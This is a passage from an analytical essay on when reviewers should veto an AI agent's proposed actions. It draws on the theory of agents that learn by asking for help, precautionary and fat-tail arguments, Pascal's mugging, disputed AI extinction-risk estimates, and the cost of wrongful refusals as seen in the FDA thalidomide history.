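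Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a matter of degree, so a workable test starts with what it would take to restore the earlier state within a relevant time, and whether the harm is serious in the first place. Together with the rule from the folder example, this test separates cases fairly well. An email to a customer can't be recalled, but suppose that one in a hundred is bad and that a bad one costs 5 dollars in apologies. The expected harm is 5 cents per email, so a review costing 1.50 dollars isn't worth it. A command that overwrites a production database might have the same one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong. If there is a fresh backup and restoration costs 100 dollars, the expected cost is 1 dollar and the review still isn't worth it. If there is no backup and the data are worth 50,000 dollars, the expected cost is 500 dollars, far more than the price of the review.

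The test works less well for things like the Davidov family's photographs, because there is no obvious figure for the cost of undoing the loss. A reviewer still puts a rough value on them by deciding how many minutes to spend looking. But the owner can best judge that value, and may not be the one reading the prompt.

Work can also become harder to reverse as it goes on. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about projects that American agencies had begun without properly studying their environmental effects. Breyer argued that courts may need to halt such a project early, because administrators are less likely to tear down one that is nearly complete. The risk to the environment therefore comes partly from the psychology of people who have already committed themselves. The reason can also be purely technical, as when an agent changes the format of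 a database and then writes ten programs that rely on the new format. Each program makes the change harder to undo, so the same check is worth more if it comes early. Sunstein adds that delay and refusal can cause irreversible losses too.

### Many small chances of ruin

The folder example involved a single decision, but an agent makes thousands. If each action carries a small chance of ruin, the overall chance grows with every action, and good results elsewhere can't offset a ruinous one, which ends the sequence.

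With a chance of 1 in 10,000 per action, the probability of surviving 10,000 actions is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the ruinous actions cuts the chance of ruin per action to 1 in 50,000 and raises the chance of survival to about 82 per cent. The table gives other cases.

| Share of ruinous actions caught | Survival over 10,000 actions | Survival over 100,000 actions |
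|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.005% |
| 80% | 82% | 14% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Review is valuable here even if ruin does no harm beyond ending the work. Without review, the agent completes about 6,300 of its 10,000 actions on average before disaster stops it. With the 80 per cent reviewer, it completes about 9,100. That reviewer could wrongly refuse up to 30 per cent of the good actions and the agent would still complete more work than it would without review.

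The table also shows that a fixed catch rate only delays ruin. The reviewer who seemed adequate over 10,000 actions is inadequate over 100,000. To keep the chance of survival at 99 per cent while the number of actions grows tenfold, the remaining risk per action must fall to a tenth. The risks need only add up to something small, so the arithmetic does not support the conclusion some people draw that no benefit justifies any chance of ruin.

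### A learner that may ask for help

For the remaining risk to keep falling, either people must check more and more carefully or the agent must learn what is dangerous. Ordinary trial and error can't safely teach it this, because the agent would have to cause a disaster to learn from it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can instead ask a mentor what to do.

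Their model runs for T steps. At each step the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows the action they would take, and the agent takes it. Each step has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Because each factor already assumes survival up to that point, the formula doesn't require the risks to be independent. The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster occurred and not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

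Plaut and colleagues measure success by regret, defined as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows. Their requirement for regret is much stricter than the usual one in learning theory, where only the average regret per step must approach zero. By the usual standard, an agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is doing well, because its error rate has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But it has made ten times as many mistakes, and that matters more than the lower rate if any of them could be fatal.

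The agent also needs some way to carry lessons over from one situation to another. The paper assumes what it calls local generalisation: using the mentor's answer from a similar situation is nearly as safe as using the right answer for this one. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. Then, for some constant K,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ K × distance between x and x′

Even with this assumption, for any method whose rate of asking falls to zero, there are environments in which the regret approaches 1 as T grows. This means that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This is true even if the agent knows K and the whole list of situations in advance.

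The proof constructs such an environment from many small risks. Situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is cut into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections, K = 1 and an agent that asks 1,000 times. The agent can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and must guess in the others, so it is wrong on about 450,000 steps. A wrong action in this construction carries a risk of only 1 in 40,000 on average, but over 450,000 wrong actions the agent's chance of survival falls below 1 in 70,000. Because each mistake carries so little risk, a reviewer who checked only the actions with a high estimated risk would not stop any of them.

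This worst case depends on a mentor whose choices follow no pattern from section to section. Most people's judgements about safety are more orderly than that. The second main theorem shows that the rate of asking and the regret can both fall to zero if the mentor decides by a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

A class of rules can be "simple enough" in either of two technical senses. The first is that its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. The class of rules "safe below some threshold, unsafe above it" has a VC dimension of 1. With two sizes of file, for example, no rule of this kind calls the larger safe and the smaller unsafe. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the situations are also somewhat spread out, so that an adversary can't aim each one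 at the exact point where the agent is unsure. The second sense allows such an adversary but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure under which even the threshold rules are too complex.

To achieve this, the agent keeps a list of candidate rules, asks the mentor what to do on a few randomly chosen steps, and gives less weight to rules that disagree with the answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes. Before acting on a rule, it also looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks the mentor. Because of local generalisation, this check limits how dangerous any one mistake can be. Both parts are necessary because a learner that is nearly always right can still make a fatal mistake in an unusual situation.

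This model differs from a human veto because the learner decides which cases a person sees, and the person supplies a safe action instead of refusing an unsafe one. The theorems are therefore about how rarely an agent can consult people, and they don't show that a reviewer who sees everything can rarely refuse. They are still relevant to proposals to exempt most actions from review. In this model, an agent can earn such exemptions if it asks first in unfamiliar cases, but no schedule that lets the rate of asking fall to zero is safe in every environment.

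The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's survival with the mentor's, so the mentor doesn't have to be perfect. But a mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster at each step survives 10,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time, and an agent that matched this mentor exactly would have no regret. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. This is a demanding standard, because the agent sends the mentor situations unlike any it has seen before, and people may also be least reliable in those situations.

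### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model leaves out two features of real work: credit for accomplishing things, and the effect of an agent's actions on the situations it faces next. The agent's only aim is to avoid disaster, and the theory compares agent and mentor on the same sequence of situations, even though a bad action may lead to a situation the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) added both features.

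They begin with a puzzle they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Without help, no method can do well here. Some earlier definitions of success avoid the problem by judging the agent only on the states it reaches. An agent in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven falls further behind at every later step.

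The proof first converts a standard learning method, which receives the right answer at every step, into one that receives answers only on randomly chosen steps. Adding the rule "ask when the situation is unfamiliar" produces a learner that avoids catastrophe. The last step keeps the same learner and shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in this general sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total shortfall is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, so if that regret approaches zero, the average shortfall per step does too. The agent can therefore become useful and self-sufficient in a world without resets, under much the same assumptions as before.

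Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a guarantee for a learner that occasionally delegates an action to an adviser to avoid traps. That analysis covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the world, so with enough time the learner could ask about every state. However, as the 2025 paper explains, Kosoy's learner can eventually outperform its adviser if the adviser takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states but guarantee only that the agent approaches the mentor's performance.

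The agent asks questions less often over time, but the rate falls very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent that takes a million steps asks on about 3 per cent of them when n is 1, 53 per cent when n is 10 and 93 per cent when n is 100. When n is 10, halving the rate takes about four million times as many steps. The agent needs so many questions because it starts with no knowledge and has to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of earlier examples would considerably reduce the number of questions, and they say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

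A harder requirement is that the agent must always recognise an unfamiliar situation. In the paper's X-ray example, a spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure of similarity would have to place them far apart. The agent needn't know why two cases differ, but it must measure the distance between them without error, and perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem. An agent that judges similarity by the wording of commands may treat deleting an archive as familiar because it has deleted a hundred scratch folders, and go ahead without asking.

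## Disputes over tiny probabilities and unbounded losses

Weighing a ruinous outcome against ordinary benefits requires a rough probability of the outcome and a finite value for the loss. Some writers argue that people have neither for the worst outcomes, and that nobody should take certain kinds of action, whatever the potential benefits. If they are right, a veto over such actions is worth having despite almost any number of false rejections.

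### A precautionary principle for ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this view to public policy. They argue that if people have reason to suspect that an action could severely harm health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it until its proponents show with near-certainty that it is safe.

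Taleb and colleagues give two reasons for abandoning cost-benefit analysis when ruin is possible. First, a society that keeps accepting the same small chance of ruin will eventually be ruined. Second, they measure harm by adding up the destruction over all the time it lasts, so ruin, which lasts forever, counts as infinite harm. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, then outweighs every finite benefit.

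Taleb and colleagues advise treating any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. Repeated exposure to risk doesn't justify this, because the risks may shrink fast enough to keep their total small. The argument from duration has a bigger gap, because ruin destroys an infinite amount only if the future would otherwise have gone on forever. If humanity would have lasted another million years, extinction would destroy a million years, a vast but finite loss that people can still multiply by a probability. Treating ruin as infinite harm also makes it impossible to compare two dangerous choices. If adopting a technology and refusing it each carry even a slight chance of ruin, both options have infinite expected harm.

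Taleb and colleagues apply the principle more narrowly than its wording suggests, limiting it to losses that are both fat-tailed and systemic, meaning that the damage spreads through a whole connected system. They would handle fat-tailed but local losses with rigorous risk management, weighing harms against benefits as usual. The principle therefore doesn't rule out crossing a road, because one pedestrian's fatal mistake doesn't make others step out at the wrong moment and may even teach them to take care. It also doesn't cover small-scale nuclear power, because an accident would mainly affect one region and scientists have studied the risks at length. In their view, it does cover genetically modified crops, because modified genes can spread to wild plants and nobody can then remove them.

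The hard part is deciding which risks belong in this narrow class. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shares the concern about fat tails but judges modified crops far less dangerous than climate change. He reasons that natural selection has already acted on countless genetic combinations over millions of years, so an artificial one is unlikely to out-compete wild plants. Taleb and colleagues also appeal to natural selection, but they argue that traditional crops have survived a long period of selection that engineered crops have not undergone. They also say that analysts can reliably identify systemic risks by studying how harm would spread, but this disagreement suggests that doing so is not so easy.

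### The dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues include infinite harm in their definition of ruin. Weitzman instead derived an infinite value from standard economic assumptions and called the result the dismal theorem.

Let C be society's future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y = ln C, so that Y falls by 2.3 each time consumption falls tenfold. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a common formula it is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes η = 2 as plausible, which makes an extra unit worth 100 times as much to people who have lost nine-tenths of their consumption. The amount that society should give up today for one more sure unit in the future is then proportional to the average

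E[C^(−η)] = E[e^(−ηY)]

Suppose Y follows a bell curve. If economists know its mean and spread, this average is finite, because as disasters get worse, their probability shrinks faster than the value of consumption in them grows. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited record, and some of the spreads that fit the record make disasters much more likely than others. Averaging over all of them turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has power-law tails. The chance that Y falls at least six standard deviations below its mean is about one in a billion if the spread is known. If the spread is estimated from ten observations, the chance of a fall at least six times that estimate is about one in 15,000.

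As Y falls, its probability now shrinks only as a power of Y, while the value of consumption grows exponentially, so the average is infinite. A longer record thins the tail, but never enough to make the average finite, because it still contains too few extreme events to estimate how likely they are.

Weitzman didn't conclude that society should pay an infinite amount. He put a floor under consumption and linked it to λ, the rate at which a society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own end. For an individual facing death, he puts the equivalent rate at about 100 times consumption per head. For a civilisation, nobody knows the figure. With η = 2, his formulas imply that to remove a probability q of the end, society should give up this share of its consumption:

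qλ / (1 + qλ)

For a half per cent chance of the end, the share is 33 per cent if λ is 100, 83 per cent if λ is 1,000, and 98 per cent if λ is 10,000. The right policy therefore depends heavily on λ, which Weitzman admits he can't determine precisely.

### How far the theorem reaches

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) accepted the mathematics but argued that it rarely applies. He studied a simpler version in which consumption has a power-law tail near zero, with an exponent k that is lower when the tail is fatter. The average is then infinite only if risk aversion is greater than 1 + k, so a fat tail isn't enough. Weitzman's version doesn't need this condition because the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail, which makes near-total collapse much more likely.

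To see how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined large falls in output and consumption, mainly in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, so risk aversion would have to be above at least 3.3, compared with Weitzman's figure of 2. This is useful evidence about national disasters but not much evidence about global ones, because a collapsing country can still get trade and aid from other countries, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world were collapsing.

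Nordhaus also objected to the formula for the value of consumption near zero. If an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars, the formula implies that society should pay no matter how small the probability of impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

His most useful point for judging vetoes is that the theorem doesn't model any decisions. A disaster with an infinite expected loss can still be irrelevant to a choice if none of the options would prevent it. A veto is worth only as much as it reduces the loss, so the size of the worst case alone can't justify it. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that no universal rule determines when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

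Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that capping the loss, trimming the tail or changing the formula can remove the infinity, but the result is then a large number that depends on how this is done. He pointed out that Nordhaus uses the same formula for consumption in his own climate models. He also doubted that people could wait and correct course later, because about a fifth of the carbon dioxide they add to the air is still there after 1,000 years.

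A calculation with ordinary money losses shows how much a cap can matter. Suppose that losses follow a power law with a minimum of 100 dollars and a tail index α, and count any loss above a cap M as M. The expected loss is

100 × [1 + ((M/100)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

or, when α is exactly 1, 100 × [1 + ln(M/100)].

| Expected loss in dollars | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | Cap of 1 trillion |
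|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 298 | 300 | 300 |
| α = 1 | 1,021 | 1,712 | 2,403 |
| α = 0.5 | 19,900 | 632,000 | 20 million |

How fast the expected loss grows as the cap rises matters more in practice than whether it is infinite without a cap. Without a cap, it is infinite at both α = 1 and α = 0.5. At α = 1, however, raising the cap a millionfold multiplies the expected loss by only 2.4, so a rough guess at the worst case is good enough. At α = 0.5, the same increase multiplies it by about 1,000, so the expected loss depends largely on that guess.

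Nordhaus suggests a similar test for building codes. Planners might first consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then add rarer and rarer ones. If the safe distance from the fault settles at, say, 100 metres, they can stop. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the tail determines the decision.

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for such behaviour in three models of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting a little more carbon dioxide. They ran each model 100,000 times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain quantities and estimated the tail index of the results. An index below 1 would mean an infinite average, as the theorem predicts. The index was well above 2 in two models, DICE and PAGE. In the third, FUND, it depended on how heavily the model discounts the future. In one set of runs, it was about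 0.5 when the discount rate for time alone was 0.1 per cent a year, and about 3.5 when that rate was 3 per cent. Anthoff and Tol also calculated the index for 2,786 published estimates. It was slightly above 1, but too close to 1 for them to rule out an infinite average.

These results come from models, not from observations of the climate. PAGE draws its uncertain quantities from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, and its thin tail is partly a result of those limits. The results support Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer can depend on modelling choices about extremes, but they don't show that the real expected loss is infinite.

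### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, anyone can block a proposal by imagining a bad enough outcome. Suppose an agent asks to rename a file, and a colleague objects that this might end civilisation. The reviewer puts the chance at one in a quadrillion. The colleague replies that the loss would be a quintillion dollars, so the expected loss is 1,000 dollars and the reviewer should refuse. If the reviewer lowers the probability, the colleague raises the loss. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's story of that name, a mugger without a weapon talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising ever larger rewards.

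Real decisions can take this form. Phillips-Robins (2022) recalls in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that some scientists thought particle accelerators had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet" that would collapse the Earth. Posner estimates that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. By that estimate, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction has an expected cost of at least $600,000.

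Finding weaknesses in the colleague's argument doesn't require a new theory of rational choice. Claims of larger losses usually deserve less belief, and if the probability falls faster than the claimed loss rises, exaggeration makes the expected loss smaller. Phillips-Robins notes that some plausible models of how people should update their beliefs work this way. Refusing to rename the file might also end civilisation, and if nothing makes one story more likely than the other, the two cancel out.

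These replies work against claims that nobody has good reason to believe, but they don't cover cases where the tiny probability is well founded. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) considers a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure but modest good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) gives the counterpart for harms, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

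The case for this strange conclusion starts with trades that nearly everyone would accept. In an example from Phillips-Robins, a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives is better than saving one life for certain. It seems just as reasonable to multiply the chance by 0.99999 again in return for vastly more lives, and to keep repeating the trade. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble should be better than saving one life for certain.

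Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain. A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of the chain of gambles must therefore reject either one of its steps or transitivity.

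Wilkinson accepts the conclusion because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One common alternative is to cap value, so that each extra good life adds less as the world approaches the cap. But then how much a gamble is worth depends on how much good the world already contains, and it seems absurd that a donor choosing a charity should need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), also finds the intuitions against fanaticism appealing but argues that they can't be defended in full generality.

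Others, including the philosopher Bradley Monton, would ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. This answers the mugger's argument, but splitting a risk into parts can bring it below any threshold. Suppose a reviewer ignores chances of ruin below one in 10 million, and an agent makes 100,000 proposals a year, each with a one-in-20-million chance of ruin. Every proposal would pass, yet the agent would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of causing ruin that year. The reviewer could apply the threshold to the year's work as a whole, but would then have to justify choosing a year rather than a day or a decade.

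Both recklessness and timidity can lead to too many vetoes. A reckless reviewer, one who is fanatical about harms, refuses useful work to avoid an almost impossible disaster. A timid reviewer may refuse work with enormous benefits because it slightly raises a modest risk.

### Probabilities of catastrophe from AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his short list of catastrophes to which the dismal theorem might apply. People who debate AI policy disagree about whether anyone can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe well enough to act on it.

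Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones, because they understand the physics. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable record or theory, which leaves only personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecasting expert gave 0.38 per cent, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that an estimate based on deaths from AI so far would probably be very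 low, but would apply only to current technology, not the future systems that people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whose estimates to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never reports a figure below 1 per cent. By their calculation, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95 per cent likely to score higher on a standard measure. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation suggests that about a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will make about world affairs.

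*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy. One of its arguments is that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has predicted AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to forecast events that happen fairly often, but estimates for the rarest events remain difficult to check.

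In an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, Phillips-Robins defends using numerical estimates because policymakers can't avoid betting. If they do nothing about a risk, they act as if its probability is too low to justify the cost of reducing it. He rejects the precautionary rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. It would ban a heart drug likely to save thousands of lives because of a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Even if that danger would kill 2 million people, the expected toll is 20 deaths. The rule is also useless against pandemics, since no policy removes the worst case. He thinks government agencies should start with cost-benefit analysis. If the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they should also explain convincingly in words why the policy makes sense.

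Phillips-Robins is right that a decision implies something about the probability, but it implies a limit, not a precise estimate. Suppose a restriction on AI costs 1 billion dollars and extinction would cost 600 trillion. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 600,000. A policymaker can consider whether that is plausible without choosing between 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. But the tournament's figures don't answer the question, because they estimate the total risk, not how much a particular restriction would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor would also want a justification that the public can examine, especially when a policy burdens particular groups, such as people who benefit from openly released AI models.

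### Reviewers with bounded losses

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that they may help companies. Most reviewers of an agent's proposals are in a position more like a company's, and their possible losses are usually bounded. Taleb and colleagues would not use the precautionary principle to manage a fat-tailed loss confined to one company. Weitzman likewise exempts cases where people have strong prior knowledge of how large the damage can be.

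Pascal's mugging fails when the possible loss has a known bound. If a harmful proposal can cause a loss of at most L and a veto gives up a benefit of b, the reviewer should approve whenever the chance of harm is below b/L. In the running example, a good proposal is worth 200 dollars and the worst one costs 10 million dollars, so the reviewer can approve any proposal with less than a one-in-50,000 chance of causing that loss. Imagining a worse outcome doesn't change this threshold unless there is reason to think the bound is wrong.

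A chance of one in 50,000 is still hard to estimate, but an agent that makes 100,000 proposals a year can build up a track record for its common types of action. Forecasters of extinction have no such record. For an unfamiliar action, the reviewer has to rely on judgement.

Owners can also set the bound themselves. They might limit an agent to spending 1,000 dollars a day, or let it write only to folders that have a backup. A limit that holds cuts off the tail whatever its shape, which more data can't do in Weitzman's model. In the calculation with capped losses, lowering the cap from a billion dollars to a million reduces the expected loss by 97 per cent at α = 0.5, but by less than 1 per cent at α = 1.5. Such limits are therefore especially useful to owners who can't rule out a very heavy tail.

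But an owner who counts only the company's losses may set the bound too low. A company worth 20 million dollars can't lose more than that, but its agent could publish the medical records of a million strangers, who would get little compensation from a bankrupt firm. Thousands of companies could also suffer losses on the same day if they use copies of the same agent and all the copies make the same mistake.

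A reviewer can borrow Phillips-Robins's requirement for an explanation in words. Before vetoing a proposal because of a remote catastrophe, the reviewer should be able to explain how the proposal could cause it and why a veto would make it less likely. "This script installs untested code on every customer's computer" would meet the requirement, but "anything could happen" would not.

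## What wrong refusals cost

A reviewer can explain exactly how a proposal might cause a catastrophe and still be wrong to refuse it, because the explanation leaves out the benefits lost by refusing. Critics think people who praise the rare veto make this mistake constantly, telling stories about one refusal that turned out well without asking how many useful proposals the same reviewer refused on equally thin evidence. Most of those refusals lost only a little, but there may have been thousands of them, and one of the refused proposals may have done more good than the disaster would have done harm.

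### When to refuse

Suppose a proposal brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a loss L if it is harmful, and let p be the chance of harm. Approving it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, and refusing it is worth nothing. The reviewer should therefore refuse when

p > B / (B + L)

If a proposal would gain 50 dollars when no harm happens, a reviewer should refuse it only if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 200,000 for a possible loss of 10 million dollars, or about 5 per cent for a possible loss of 1,000 dollars. Defenders of the veto point to the first figure, and critics point to the second. With a 2 per cent chance of losing 1,000 dollars, the proposal is worth 29 dollars on average, so refusing it is a mistake even if the harm would have happened.

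B is the value lost by refusing, which may be less than the whole benefit. If the agent can do the same job safely for 5 dollars more, refusing costs only 5 dollars, and the threshold for a 1,000-dollar loss falls to about 0.5 per cent.

### The burden of false alarms

Reviewers don't know p, so they make errors in both directions. Suppose one proposal in 100,000 is disastrous, and a reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it but also refuses 1 per cent of the good ones, which are worth 50 dollars each. The wrong refusals cost about 50,000 dollars. If the disaster would cost D, review pays only if

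0.8 × D > 0.01 × 100,000 × 50

or D > 62,500 dollars, before the reviewer's wages. At 1.50 dollars per review, wages add 150,000 dollars and raise the figure to 250,000.

This reviewer wrongly refuses about 1,250 proposals for every disaster stopped. If the disaster would cost 10 million dollars, the reviews are still worth 7.8 million after wages.

The critics have a better argument against extra strictness. Suppose a manager tells the reviewer to be more careful after a near miss. This raises the chance of stopping the disaster from 80 to 90 per cent, but it also raises the share of good proposals refused from 1 to 5 per cent. The change costs another 200,000 dollars, so it is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than 2 million. If the disaster would cost 1 million, the company should keep the reviewer but reject the stricter policy. One veto that prevented a disaster is therefore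 weak evidence that more vetoes would be better.

### Thalidomide

Both sides cite the same case from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist new to the agency, was reviewing an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad already prescribed for morning sickness.

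A 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject such an application. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, Kelsey wanted clinical data but found anecdotes, and she rejected the application four times. In February 1961, she read a doctor's report of nerve damage in British patients and asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. A Merrell executive called her superior to complain. Merrell was on its fifth attempt when doctors in Germany and Australia traced a wave of birth defects to thalidomide, and the company withdrew the application.

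Thalidomide severely harmed more than 10,000 children (Vargesson, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, 2015). UChicago Medicine counts 17 American cases, ten of them linked to samples that Merrell had given doctors for a trial. At the time, companies could hand out unapproved drugs for testing with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, 624 of them reported as pregnant (Seidman, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, 1977). Kelsey could block sales of the drug, but not its distribution for testing.

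Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she refused to approve it. A reviewer who insists on evidence can stop a disaster that nobody has foreseen, but also delays good drugs whose makers have weak evidence.

*Two Thalidomide Disasters*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes that Kelsey deserves the credit. It cites a man who recalled working with her at a drug company after her FDA career and said she caused the delay by losing some of Merrell's papers. That recollection is hard to reconcile with her four rejections and written demands for evidence, or with her retirement from the FDA at 90. The article argues more convincingly that delay protects any regulator from blame for dangerous drugs, because patients in other countries discover the dangers first.

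Doctors now prescribe thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and for complications of leprosy, under schemes that check that patients are not pregnant. A permanent refusal would have lost those benefits. But conditions on approval can fail too. Vargesson reports that leprosy patients in Brazil have shared their pills, and that the same birth defects have appeared there again.

### The price of stricter rules

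In 1962, Congress responded to thalidomide by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that approvals of new drugs had fallen 61 per cent below the number he would have expected without the law, the Cato Institute reports.

According to Seidman, Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before the 1962 change, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they learned the truth. He compared demand at launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He put the gain from avoiding ineffective drugs at about 100 million dollars a year, but estimated that patients lost 300 to 400 million from the reduced flow of drugs and information, and another 50 million from weaker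 competition.

The net loss is 250 to 350 million dollars a year, but this figure leaves out disasters. Peltzman considered them separately and more speculatively, and thought the country would probably do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster progress. By his figures, if the stricter rules prevented one disaster every 20 years, and each would have harmed 10,000 children, the rules would cost roughly 500,000 to 700,000 dollars per child protected, in the dollars of the time. Many people would think that a good bargain. If the rules prevented such a disaster only once in 200 years, the cost per child would be ten times as high. Nobody knew the true rate, and Kelsey's refusal is weak evidence about it because she was using the older law of 1938.

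Peltzman measured value by what doctors chose to prescribe, and Senator Gaylord Nelson fairly objected that doctors often prescribed badly. FDA officials also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady, although Peltzman thought their way of choosing those drugs was too subjective. An economist on a later government review concluded that the evidence was too weak for a firm judgement either way.

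There is better evidence that individual reviewers can refuse too much. FDA staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs distrusted the companies and thought the market already had enough drugs. Between 1968 and 1972, the agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell, who compared American and British medicine in those years, found that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. In 1974, the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the agency's claim that Americans were missing nothing of value.

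Refusal doesn't always leave patients with the safe alternative a regulator has in mind. Mulligan (2022) argues in *Peltzman Revisited* that any accounting must include the possibly unsafe and ineffective treatments people use while they wait for approval.

### Different diseases, different thresholds

A useless drug sometimes does well in a trial by luck, so regulators usually require trials strict enough that only 2.5 per cent of useless drugs would pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) argue that this limit should depend on the disease, because refusing an effective drug harms dying patients far more than those with a mild illness.

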